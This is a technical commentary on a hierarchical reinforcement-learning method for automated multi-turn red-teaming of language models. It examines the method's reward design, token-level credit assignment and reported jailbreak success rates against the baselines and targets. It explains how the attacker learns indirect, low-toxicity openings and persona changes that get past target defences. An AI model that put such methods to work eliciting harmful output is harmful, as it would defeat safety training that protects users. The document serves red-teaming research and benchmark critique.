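In the formulas, the strategy policy receives the goal $\sigma$. The utterance policy receives only the guide and the conversation, so it has to rely on the guide. If it also received the goal, it could ignore the guide and ask for the goal directly. The strategy policy's choices would then have little effect, and it would learn little from the results about which approaches work.

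The idea dates from the early 1990s, when Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers to find a goal in a maze. Under their principle of information hiding, a sub-manager has access to the task its manager has set but not the task the manager received from above, so each level has a smaller problem to learn. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager with access to the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, but giving every level all the information would mean each had to learn the whole problem.

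The drawback should be minor here, because the utterance policy writes only one message before the strategy policy chooses again. If a reply unexpectedly makes the goal achievable, the strategy policy can use that in its next guide.

However, in the main version, the utterance policy still reads the goal at every turn, because the fixed guides contain the original question. The strategy policy decides the approach, but nothing prevents the utterance policy from asking the question directly. In the second version, how much of the goal the utterance policy sees depends on what the strategy policy writes.

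### What the strategy policy learns to value

The high-level critic estimates $Q_1$, the value of giving a particular guide at a particular point in the conversation. Leaving out the goal, which the critic also receives, the equation is in essence

$$Q_1(s_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_t \mid s_t, a_t) - R(a_t \mid s_t) + \gamma\, Q_1(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $R$ is the guard model's harm score, from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the utterance policy's possible messages, the target's possible replies, and the next guide.

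The first term rewards a harmful reply. The second subtracts the harm in the attacker's own message, so the difference measures how much harm the target added. An attacker that writes harmful text and gets the target to repeat it gains almost nothing. Belaire and colleagues add that a less toxic message is also harder for the target's defences to detect. The third term is the discounted value of the rest of the conversation, so a guide can earn credit for a success several turns later.

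The table shows how the terms combine for three possible openings, with invented scores and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Opening | Harm of message | Harm of reply | Value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild question, mild answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Explicit request, refusal | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| Explicit request, full answer | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The mild question gets the highest total even though its reply is almost harmless, because the critic predicts that it will lead to harmful replies later. The explicit request that gets a full answer scores much lower, although a developer would find it the most alarming of the three. The equation therefore steers the attacker towards indirect approaches. This is reasonable if simpler tests have already found the failures that blunt requests cause, but it means the total doesn't measure how serious a failure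 is.

RedTWIZ also penalised harm in the attacker's messages, but reduced the penalty to zero by the last turn. Here the penalty has full weight throughout, so the final request also has to look harmless to earn the full reward.

The equation also adds up harm over the whole conversation, so three replies that each add 0.3 are worth more than one that adds 0.8. The tests, however, count a success as soon as one reply is toxic. None of the reward terms refers to the goal, so a harmful reply on an unrelated subject earns as much as one that answers the original question. RLbreaker's reference answers were meant to avoid this problem. The goal affects training only through the inputs to the policies and critics.

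### Keeping the message faithful to the guide

The utterance policy has its own score for each message:

$$\mathcal{G} = R(y_t \mid s_t, a_t) - R(a_t \mid s_t) + J(g_t, a_t), \qquad J(g_t, a_t) = \frac{\omega_g \cdot \omega_a}{\|\omega_g\|\,\|\omega_a\|}.$$

The first two terms are the same as before. The new term, $J$, is the cosine similarity between $\omega_g$ and $\omega_a$, the embeddings of the guide and the message. RLbreaker used the same measure to compare answers. (The published formula has the length of $\omega_g$ twice in the denominator, apparently a misprint, since the text calls the term cosine similarity.) A masking procedure then divides the score among the message's tokens.

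Belaire and colleagues introduced $J$ so that the utterance policy would follow the strategy instead of settling on whichever single message scores best immediately. That risk exists because the utterance policy's reward covers only the current turn, with discounting only across the tokens within a message. In ArCHer, by contrast, every token gets credit based on the expected future of the conversation. In Belaire and colleagues' method, the strategy policy plans for later turns, and $J$ is the main way that planning affects the wording.

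Suppose that a patient message adds 0.05 of harm and an impatient one adds 0.15. On harm alone, the utterance policy would learn to prefer the impatient message. If their similarities to the guide are 0.7 and 0.3, the totals become 0.75 and 0.45, and the patient message wins. (These scores are invented as well.)

The similarity term also helps early in training, when the attacker rarely succeeds and the harm scores provide little information. Dayan and Hinton saw a similar benefit in their maze. They rewarded sub-managers for obeying even mistaken orders, so the lower levels became competent before the system first reached its goal.

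Dayan and Hinton went further and hid the outside reward from the sub-managers completely. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is less strict and is a close precedent for the red-teaming formula. Its lower level, the Worker, maximises the reward from the environment plus a weighted bonus, also based on cosine similarity, for following the upper level's goals. The red-teaming formula gives similarity and harm equal weight.

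In the 2017 system, however, a goal is a direction in the space of the network's internal states, and the Worker gets its bonus for moving the state in that direction. $J$ compares the text of an instruction with that of a message, so it measures how similar they are, not how well the message carries out the instruction. "Shade two quarters of a square" carries out the instruction "have the pupil check with a drawing" well, but a message that just repeated the instruction would get a perfect similarity score.

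This is a particular problem for the fixed guides. They contain the original question, so a message can raise its similarity by moving closer to that question, which may make it blunter. The penalty for harm in the message discourages this. But staying close to the question also helps keep the attacker on the subject, which the harm scores alone don't do.

### Training two policies and two critics

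All components use the same frozen language model, with small trainable parts added for each policy and critic. The attacker holds conversations with the target, and the guard model scores them. The high-level critic learns to predict the value of the strategy policy's choices, and the low-level critic does the same for the tokens of a message. PPO then adjusts each policy towards the choices to which its critic assigns higher values, and the cycle repeats.

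When both policies learn at once, the utterance policy may ignore the guide and still succeed, and the strategy policy then gets credit for an approach that wasn't used. Dayan and Hinton prevented this by updating a manager's estimates only when the levels below had followed its instructions. Belaire and colleagues include no such filter in their equations and rely on the similarity term to encourage the utterance policy to follow the guide.

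The high-level critic also helps to choose messages during training. The utterance policy writes several candidates for the same guide, and the system usually sends the one the critic rates highest, but occasionally picks at random to maintain variety. This makes exploration more efficient, but a guide may get credit for a message that the utterance policy would rarely produce in one try.

The critic's input is the guide in the value equation but the finished message in the pseudocode, so it is not entirely clear what the critic evaluates. To rank several messages written for one guide, it must take the messages into account. Such a critic is close to ArCHer's and doesn't separate the quality of a guide from the quality of the message, so a clumsy message counts against even a sensible guide. Averaging the estimate over several messages for the same guide would reduce this problem.

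### Whether it was the first hierarchical attacker

Belaire and colleagues present their system as the first principled application of hierarchical reinforcement learning to automated red-teaming. They argue that ArCHer, the obvious other candidate, works at two sequence levels but does not decompose the task.

The description of ArCHer is fair, because Zhou and colleagues define the high-level action as the utterance itself, so the system takes that action by writing the tokens. A single policy makes every choice, and it never commits to an approach before it starts to write. The red-teaming system adds a separate policy that chooses a guide, and that choice can be right or wrong independently of the wording.

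ArCHer can still be called hierarchical. Klissarov and colleagues describe the field as developing agents that learn, predict and act at several levels of abstraction, and ArCHer learns and predicts at two levels, although it acts at only one. The two systems also work on the same timescale. A guide and a high-level action in ArCHer each last for one message, so neither system commits to a course of action over several turns.

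It also doesn't follow that adding a strategy policy makes an attacker better. Showing that would require comparing attackers with and without one, using the same language model, reward and amount of interaction with the target.

Other parts of the design also have predecessors:

- Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, had already applied the technique to conversation. They wanted to make a chatbot less toxic and repetitive, so their purpose was the reverse of an attacker's.
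- *ASTPrompter* (2024) treats attacks over several turns as an established branch of automated red-teaming.
- *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates what to attempt from how to word it. Its system first generates a varied set of goals and then trains an attacker on them by reinforcement learning. The goals define what the attacker should achieve, whereas a guide suggests how to approach a goal that is already given.

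The strongest counterexample is Dialogue Action Tokens, which used reinforcement learning to train a planner that makes a new choice at every turn of a red-teaming conversation. Most definitions would count this as hierarchical control, although the language model stayed frozen. A narrower claim holds up better, which is that the 2025 system is the first of those described so far to train both a strategy policy with readable guides and the policy that writes the messages.

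### Does the strategy policy plan ahead?

Belaire and colleagues also looked at the order in which the trained classifier chooses its guides, but only in the version with fixed guides, where each choice falls into one of ten categories. The classifier tends to open with a clarifying question and then vary its persona from turn to turn.

The classifier only maps the conversation to ten probabilities, although this pattern looks like a plan to start gently and then try different angles. Klissarov and colleagues define planning more strictly, as working out decisions with a model of the environment. A planning attacker might simulate the target's likely replies to several messages before choosing one, which the classifier doesn't do.

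In a looser sense, a policy could be said to plan if it has learned to make early choices that help later. The value equation allows this because it credits an early guide for later success. But the observed pattern has simpler explanations. A clarifying question contains little harm, so it avoids the penalty on the attacker's own message. Suppose the question scores 0.02 and gets a reply that scores 0.02, for an immediate reward of 0. Suppose also that a more pointed opening scores 0.40 and gets a refusal that scores 0.05, for a reward of −0.35. With these invented scores, even a learner that considered only immediate reward would open with the clarifying question.

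The opening would also be an odd choice if it were deliberate, because the target has not yet said anything to clarify. The guide contains the original question, so the utterance policy may be treating the guide as an instruction to ask about the subject in general terms. A guide's name may therefore poorly describe what the message does.

Changes of persona are also ambiguous. They could be a response to the target's replies, but a policy that assigned similar probabilities to several personas would also switch between them through random sampling. A fixed schedule that didn't depend on the replies could produce the same transitions.

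Human attackers would be a useful comparison. Ding (2026), in *Modeling Human Adversarial Strategy Adaptation in Multi-Turn Language Model Interactions*, divides their conversations into goals, strategies and tactics, which roughly correspond to the goal, the guide and the wording here. If the learned policy changed strategy in the same circumstances as skilled people, that would suggest it had learned something about conversations and not only about its reward.

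A more direct test would be to hold the attacker's first message fixed, change only the target's reply, and check whether the next guide changes. Retraining the policy with $\gamma = 0$ would show whether the gentle opening depends on future rewards. If the policy still opened with a clarifying question, the penalty on its own messages would be enough to explain that opening.

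## Token-level reward: which words earned the credit

The utterance policy writes a message one token at a time, but its score $\mathcal{G}$ is a single number that arrives after the target has replied. If a 60-token message scores well, the simplest update makes all 60 tokens more likely, including those that made no difference. When a tutor opens a good question with "Well", that word gets as much credit as the question. The error averages out because "Well" also opens bad questions, but this takes many samples. *OPPO* (2026), which is about training models to reason, describes the problem as variance. Giving every token the same credit spreads the randomness of the final result over all positions, whereas good token-level credit concentrates the signal on the tokens responsible.

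Two simple methods spread a score over tokens without working out what each token did. An even split gives each of the 60 tokens one sixtieth of the score. A decayed reward gives the last token the full score and multiplies it by $\gamma$ for each step back, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the first token gets 0.55 of the score. The even split treats "Well" like any other word, and the decay favours the end of the message even if the decisive word came first. Belaire and colleagues argue that early tokens are not inherently less valuable than late ones, and that some tokens matter much more than others.

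### Scoring a message with a word missing

Their alternative is to remove a word and measure how much the score changes. Once the reply has arrived, the system scores the whole message, replaces one token with a blank, and scores the message again. Every other token keeps its position. The token's reward is the difference:

$$r(\tau_i) = \mathcal{G}(a_t) - \mathcal{G}(a_t - \tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th token and $a_t - \tau_i$ is the message with that token blanked. The conversation, the guide and the target's reply stay the same in both scores. Economists would call this difference a marginal contribution. It can be negative, so training can discourage an unhelpful word in a message that did well overall, which neither the even split nor the decay can do.

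The method fails when either of two words is enough to keep a sentence's score high. Belaire and colleagues illustrate this with "Mutiny the pirate and steal his ship", which stops sounding hostile only when both "Mutiny" and "steal" are missing. Suppose each word is one token and, using invented scores, the sentence gets 0.9 if at least one of those two words is present and 0.1 if neither is. Blanking any single word leaves the score at 0.9, so every word gets a reward of 0, even though the sentence scored well.

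The solution is to blank pairs of words as well. With "Mutiny", "steal" and "ship" as the candidates, there are six masks:

| Words blanked | Score | Drop from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutiny | 0.9 | 0 |
| steal | 0.9 | 0 |
| ship | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mutiny and steal | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mutiny and ship | 0.9 | 0 |
| steal and ship | 0.9 | 0 |

A token's reward is now the average drop over all the masks that include it:

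$$r(\tau_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_i|} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_i} \big[\mathcal{G}(a_t) - \mathcal{G}(a_t - m)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the set of masks containing $\tau_i$. "Mutiny" is in three masks, with drops of 0, 0.8 and 0, so it gets $0.8/3 \approx 0.27$. "Steal" gets the same, and "ship" gets 0.

A 60-token message has 1,770 pairs of tokens, too many to score for every message. The system therefore considers only the $k$ tokens that receive the most attention when Llama Guard processes the message. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly each token influences the processing of others. With $k = 5$, there are five single-token masks and ten pairs, or 15 masks in total. The other tokens are in no mask, so the formula gives them no reward of their own.

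Masking pairs doesn't solve the problem completely. If three words can stand in for one another, no pair includes all three, so each word gets 0 again. This is more likely with real tokens, which are often fragments of words. If "Mutiny" took up two tokens, removing both hostile words would require masking three tokens.

### Passing credit back to earlier words

A word can also matter because of what it leads to. The low-level critic therefore adds the discounted value of later tokens to each token's own reward:

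$$V(\tau_i) = r(\tau_i) + \gamma \sum_{\tau_{i+1}} P(\tau_{i+1})\,V(\tau_{i+1}).$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, each weighted by the probability $P$ that the utterance policy assigns to it. Suppose the policy was certain to write the pirate sentence. With $\gamma = 0.99$, "steal" has a value of 0.27, and the three words before it have values of about 0.26 each, although they earned no reward themselves. "Mutiny" has a value of 0.52, which is its own reward of 0.27 plus the discounted value of what follows. "His" and "ship" have values of 0 because nothing after "steal" earned a reward.

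The token "the" has a value of 0.26 only because "steal" was still to come, not because "the" was a good choice. If "the" almost always follows "Mutiny", choosing it barely changes the expected reward, so its advantage is close to zero.

*OPPO* uses the same reasoning to define ideal token credit. If $V_t$ is the expected final reward before token $t$, the credit for that token is

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

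and the credits add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. Suppose the policy expected 0.5 before writing the pirate sentence. "Mutiny" guarantees a score of 0.9 and earns 0.4. "Steal" earns nothing, because the score was already settled when the policy chose it.

The masks treat "Mutiny" and "steal" alike because the masks are applied to the finished sentence, where both words have the same role. A policy that writes from left to right chooses the two words in different situations, and only the first choice affected the score. Crediting the words in a finished text is therefore different from crediting the decisions that produced it.

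### What the masks measure

The scorer runs again on the message with blanks and the target's original reply, but the target never receives the blanked message. Suppose a tutor writes, "Please tell me what two quarters make," and a pupil who dislikes being ordered about answers, "A half." Without the word "quarters", a marker couldn't tell whether the answer was right, so "quarters" earns credit. Blanking "please" doesn't change the mark, so "please" earns nothing, even if the pupil would have refused to answer without it.

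The masks have the same blind spot in red-teaming. They show which words affect the guard model's assessment, but not which words persuaded the target to answer. Writing out the difference for one token shows how far this goes. Leaving out the conversation, which is the same in every term, the reward is

$$\big[R(y_t \mid a_t) - R(y_t \mid a_t - \tau_i)\big] - \big[R(a_t) - R(a_t - \tau_i)\big] + \big[J(g_t, a_t) - J(g_t, a_t - \tau_i)\big].$$

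Only the first bracket involves the reply. It measures how much more harmful the same reply looks when the token is present. The bracket is zero if the score is the same with or without the token, whether the reply is harmful and scores 0.95 or is a refusal and scores 0.05. The token then gets the same reward whether the attack worked or failed, made up only of a penalty for a harmful-sounding word and a bonus for a word that brings the message closer to the guide.

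In the pirate example, the hostility is in the attacker's own message, so the penalty in the full formula would take credit away from "Mutiny" and "steal" unless they also made the reply look worse or matched the guide.

The more Llama Guard's score for a reply depends on the message before it, the less often the first bracket is zero. A reply such as "Yes, that would work" is harmful only in light of the question, so masking can be informative there. The strategy policy avoids the problem because its critic learns from the reply's score rather than from differences between masked versions.

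A direct test would send the altered message to the target and compare the replies. With 15 masks, it would need at least 15 extra queries per message, and more to average out random variation in the replies. It would also need natural substitutes for the missing words, since the blanks may affect the target's reply.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a related method called VinePPO. It stops partway through a text, samples several continuations, and uses their average final reward as the value of that point. VinePPO outperformed ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems. For an attacker, each continuation would be a new message for the target to answer, so the values would reflect the target's behavior. But sampling four continuations at each of 60 tokens would take 240 extra messages.

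Even resampling may not isolate the effect of one token. The survey warns that feeding a partial text back into a model can differ from resuming the original run, because the model's internal state may not be the same. It recommends repeating a run unchanged to measure how much the results vary, so that researchers don't mistake this variation for a token's effect.

### Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, took a more systematic approach to masking for ordinary preference training, in which a reward model scores complete replies. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If the pieces of a text join one at a time in random order, a piece's Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival changes the score. For a text with $N$ pieces,

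$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of pieces without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the pieces in $S$ are present. In the pirate sentence, "Mutiny" arrives before "steal" in half of the orders and raises the score by 0.8. In the other half it changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4, and so is that of "steal".

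The table compares the methods on the same invented scores. The last row assumes an expected score of 0.5 before the first word.

| Method | Mutiny | steal | ship | Sum over the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split over seven words | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Single masks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masks of one and two words | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
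| Change in expected score | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the score with every piece missing, which is 0.8 here. Cao and colleagues set the score of an empty text to zero, so their credits add up to the full score. They prove that a policy optimal for the divided reward is also optimal for the original. The masks of one and two words have no such guarantee.

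Suppose a different message also scores 0.9, but only one word matters, and removing it drops the score to 0.1. With three candidates, every mask containing that word produces a drop of 0.8, so the word gets 0.8. The other two words each get 0.27, because one of the three masks containing each also contains the responsible word. The total is 1.33, compared with 0.53 for the pirate sentence, although both messages have the same score. The token reward therefore favours messages that depend on a single word, and it also credits words that had no effect on the score. A Shapley value gives a word credit only if adding it changes the score of some combination.

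These guarantees require a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs a score for each of the $2^N$ combinations of $N$ pieces. Cao and colleagues reduced this to roughly $N^2$ by grouping the pieces according to the grammar of the sentence and treating distant groups as single blocks. In longer texts, they also used phrases or sentences as the pieces. On a summarisation task, using single tokens as the pieces gave less reward per hour of computing than an attention-based method, while using phrases gave more.

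The experiments compared Shapley credit with an even split and with a reward on the last token only. The figures are average reward-model scores, on a different scale for each task.

| Task | Last token only | Even split | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Splitting the reward evenly across tokens helped with film reviews, made little difference to summaries and did worse on instructions, so having a reward at every token was not enough by itself. Because the reward model supplied both the training signal and these scores, the gains could partly reflect better exploitation of that model. Separate language-model judges also preferred the Shapley-trained models to those trained on the last-token reward, in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions.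 This is a smaller advantage than the summary scores suggest.

Cao and colleagues also criticise the use of attention to assign credit. In their example of a film review, an attention-based method gave most of the credit to the final full stop. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't mark a word as harmful to the result. The red-teaming system avoids this second problem because it uses attention only to choose the shortlist and uses the masks to set the reward. But punctuation on the shortlist still takes the place of a word that may have mattered.

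Both methods need the scorer to score incomplete text reliably. Cao and colleagues say that the ideal value of a partial text would be its average score after the policy filled the gaps, but they use blanks because they are more practical. The problem should be smaller with masks of one or two tokens, which leave most of the message intact.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Another approach trains a reward function to score each token directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, start with rankings of complete texts and no labels for individual words. Their reward function scores every token, and an aggregation function $f$ combines the scores into one for the text. For a pair of texts, training makes the better one more likely to win under

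$$P(\text{text 1 beats text 2}) = \frac{e^{f_1}}{e^{f_1}+e^{f_2}}.$$

The choice of $f$ affects which tokens get credit. A sum favours long texts, since ten tokens scoring 0.5 add up to more than six scoring 0.7. An average removes this bias. A soft maximum, which depends mainly on the highest scores, suits tasks where one key token can matter more than several mediocre ones.

In a later update, Yang and colleagues compared token-level rewards with a single reward for the whole reply, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model. Token-level rewards raised its score from 40.8 to 45.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.6 to 49.3 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model.

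Single tokens may still be too small a unit to reward. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, note that a fragment such as "Brit" has little meaning until later tokens complete it, and that the usual reward model scores each token without seeing later ones. They therefore reward short segments. A new segment starts wherever the next token is hard for a language model to predict. This assumes that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. Each segment gets one score, which the method divides evenly among its tokens.

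The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by models trained with each kind of reward. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for reply length.

| Starting model and test | Whole reply | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | 31.3 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Phi3.1-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Phi3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | 19.5 | 23.2 | 28.5 |
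| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

Rewarding segments worked best in every row, while rewarding tokens did worse in one row than giving a single reward for the whole reply. This agrees with the computing-time results for Shapley credit, where phrases were also a better unit than tokens. The red-teaming system works with single tokens and pairs of tokens, which need not be adjacent or form complete words.

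Another experiment shows the risk of reusing an existing scorer. When Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini using segment scores from a reward model that had been trained on whole replies, its AlpacaEval result fell from 18.9% to 14.4%. Llama Guard was also built to classify complete messages, so using it to score masked messages may carry a similar risk. The comparison is loose, because a message with one or two blanks is much closer to a complete text than the opening segments of a reply are.

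Learned rewards and masks also draw on different information. A learned reward reflects which texts people or judges preferred across many examples, so it can pick up words that tend to go with good outcomes, though those words may not cause them. Masks need no preference data and can account for later words, but they depend entirely on how the scorer rates one finished exchange.

### The attribution ablation

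Belaire and colleagues compared their reward with three alternatives: single masks only, an even split, and the decayed reward. The full version with pairs performed best, and they conclude that the system needs pairwise interactions to perform well. They present the comparison as training curves rather than a table of attack success rates, so the size of the benefit is hard to relate to their main results.

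The poor result for single masks fits the pirate example, since interchangeable words would leave the utterance policy with little signal. But the methods also differ in total reward. Splitting a score of 0.9 evenly gives a total of 0.9. The decayed version, taken literally, gives a 60-token message about 45 times its score, while the total from masks depends on how many words share responsibility. Unless the training code rescales these rewards, one method could do better because the size of its rewards is better suited to learning.

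A cleaner control would calculate the masked rewards as usual and then shuffle them among the tokens of the same message, changing only their placement. If training with the shuffled rewards worked as well as training with the original ones, the benefit could not come from identifying the right words.

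## What the two-level attacker achieved, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Belaire and colleagues built both policies on Llama-3.1-8B and trained them against an open target of the same size. They trained five copies from different random starting points and tested them on five samples of 100 held-out requests. A conversation could last five or thirty turns, and one toxic reply was enough to count it as a success.

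They adapted six earlier methods to the same protocol. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a prompt after each failure. Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of varied prompts and mutates them, and Ferret adds a model that predicts which mutation will work. WildTeaming recombines tactics found in real users' jailbreaks, and HARM fine-tunes an attacker on multi-turn conversations. The sixth method is GCG, which was also a baseline for Dialogue Action Tokens. The table gives the success rates reported in the first version of the paper for HarmBench requests, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target.

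| Method | Myopic, 5 turns | Context-aware, 5 turns | Myopic, 30 turns | Context-aware, 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level attacker | 75.2% | 62.5% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| WildTeaming | 65.0% | 10.3% | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| PAIR | 38.75% | 22.6% | 93.0% | 52.5% |
| Ferret | 31.25% | 23.8% | 93.0% | 82.5% |
| GCG | 15.0% | 18.2% | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 12.3% | 4.6% | 55.0% | 11.0% |
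| HARM | 10.2% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 22.0% |

The two-level attacker scores highest in every column, and its lead is largest against a context-aware target with five turns. The thirty-turn myopic test does little to distinguish the methods, since four of them score 93% or more.

The attacker also worked on models it had not trained against. On GPT-4o, with thirty turns and full context, it succeeded on 55.0% of HarmBench requests when the strategy policy wrote its own guides and on 43.5% when it used the ten fixed guides. The best baseline on GPT-4o was MTSA, a multi-turn method added in the revised paper, which reached 31.5%. On GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent OpenAI model, the attacker's five-turn success rate was 35.0% in the myopic setting and 41.0% in the context-aware setting.

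The two-level attacker did not always score highest. On WildBench requests with Llama-3.1-8B, WildTeaming scored 77.5%, ahead of the two-level attacker's 76.0% with written guides and 74.5% with fixed ones. On JailbreakBench requests with the larger Mixtral-8x22B, PAIR's 65.5% is within a point of the fixed-guide version. WildBench is also an odd choice for testing attacks, because it collects challenging tasks from real users rather than harmful requests. A success there means the target said something toxic at some point, which may have little to do with the task.

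Neither written nor fixed guides are consistently better. The two tie on HarmBench against the 8B version of Llama-3.1, and fixed guides are about two points ahead against the 70B version. The only large gap is on GPT-4o, where written guides do better. This may be because a harder target calls for guides that respond to its last reply, but it is only one comparison.

### Does the history help the target?

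Belaire and colleagues want the field to move to context-aware tests, and the results on their main target support their claim that hiding the conversation history from the target inflates attack success. The two-level attacker's success at five turns fell by 12.7 points when the target had the whole conversation, and WildTeaming's fell by almost 55. WildTeaming writes prompts meant to stand alone, so the history may contain the same aim several times.

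GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite effect, with a rate six points higher when it had the history. A gap of that size could easily be chance if each rate is based on 100 conversations, and would be borderline significant with 500. GCG and HARM also did slightly better against the context-aware Llama at five turns, though not at thirty. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence for a general rule about targets.

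### What a success rate counts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that papers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. In one published comparison, a method that drew 392 replies per goal scored 89%, while GCG, which drew one, scored 31%. A request that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability $1-0.99^{392} = 0.98$, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

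The same arithmetic applies to the two-level attacker's thirty-turn results. Thirty turns with a myopic target amount to six sets of five separate attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, PAIR's five-turn rate of 38.75% would imply

$$1-(1-0.3875)^6 = 94.7\%$$

at thirty turns, and the measured rate is 93.0%. PAIR's high score is about what repetition alone would give. With a context-aware target the rule breaks down in both directions. It predicts 78% for PAIR, which reached 52.5%, and 48% for WildTeaming, which reached 76.0%.

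Repeating a request is also a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B, 50 times each with very random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge. A thirty-turn test therefore needs a baseline that repeats the request thirty times.

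The number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional scene. Rewriting led by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 replies per goal and the fictional scene only one. When each was allowed up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points, although this change also cut its parallel searches from five to one.

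The judge and its threshold matter at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, with a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 31 of the 50 replies they read from one target, the model had only translated the request back into English.

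### Baselines away from home

Putting every method under one protocol removes some of these differences, but it can handicap a method built for another protocol. Belaire and colleagues added the conversation history to the attacker's prompt for baselines that normally ignore it. Those baselines were not designed or tuned to use the history, whereas the two-level attacker was trained in conversations of this kind, with rewards from the guard model.

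Such results can be hard to interpret. X-Teaming, a multi-agent method in the revised paper, scored 86.1% on HarmBench against the 8B Llama but 12.1% against the 70B version, while Ferret scored about 82% against both. The larger model may resist X-Teaming unusually well, or the adapted version of X-Teaming may not have worked properly on that model. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of X-Teaming and Crescendo into a new attack that beat both on 19 of 21 targets, so the published configurations were not the strongest available baselines.

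The main and appendix tables within the revised version also give different figures for some of the attacker's own HarmBench scores on the 8B target, and for X-Teaming and MTSA. This leaves the margin over the two newest baselines uncertain. The discrepancies matter less for the older baselines, where most gaps are wide, and for the ablation, which compares variants of one system.

The two versions also define the guard score in opposite directions. The first uses the probability that Llama Guard assigns to "safe", and the revised one uses "unsafe". The first definition looks like a slip in the write-up, since the surrounding text describes the score as a measure of harm. It doesn't change the reported success rates, but anyone who trains an attacker with that formula would reward it for writing harmful messages that get harmless replies.

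### What the second level adds

The ablation in the revised paper trains or freezes each level separately. Its top score matches the five-turn myopic result, so the other scores presumably come from the same setting.

| Variant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
| Utterance level trained, strategy level frozen | 47.0% |
| Strategy level trained, utterance level frozen | 40.7% |
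| Utterance level alone | 31.2% |
| No training | 2.1% |

The caption claims that even the partly frozen variants beat the baselines. They beat most of them, but WildTeaming scored 65.0% in that setting.

The full system scores 44 points higher than the utterance level alone. Adding a frozen strategy level accounts for about 16 of those points. This gain comes from extra prompting, since a frozen strategy level has learned nothing about which approach works. Training the strategy level adds the other 28 points, which are the paper's best evidence that learning to choose an approach helps.

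Training each level helps less when the other is already trained. Compared with no training, training only the strategy level adds 38.6 points and training only the utterance level adds 44.9. Training both adds 73.1 points, less than the 83.5-point sum of the separate gains, so there is no sign here that combining them brings an extra benefit. The two kinds of training seem to solve some of the same requests.

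Several other explanations remain:

- **The goal may disappear with the guide.** The thirty-turn tests include a version with blank guides, which the appendix labels as the low level alone. It scored 35.0% on the 8B target, against 97.0% with guides. But the utterance policy normally learns the goal from the guide, so a blank one may leave it without the request as well as without a strategy. The pseudocode is ambiguous about whether the conversation starts with the goal.
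- **The choice may matter less than having an instruction.** When Belaire and colleagues varied the number of fixed guides, more guides improved the attacker only slightly. If choosing well among approaches were the main benefit, a longer list should have helped more, unless a few guides do nearly all the work.
- **The untrained attacker may refuse.** It starts as a safety-trained chat model, and part of the jump from 2.1% could come from unlearning refusals. Any successful training might do that, with or without a hierarchy.
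- **The full system gets more training.** It updates two policies where the partly frozen variants update one. A single policy with the same total compute might close some of the gap.

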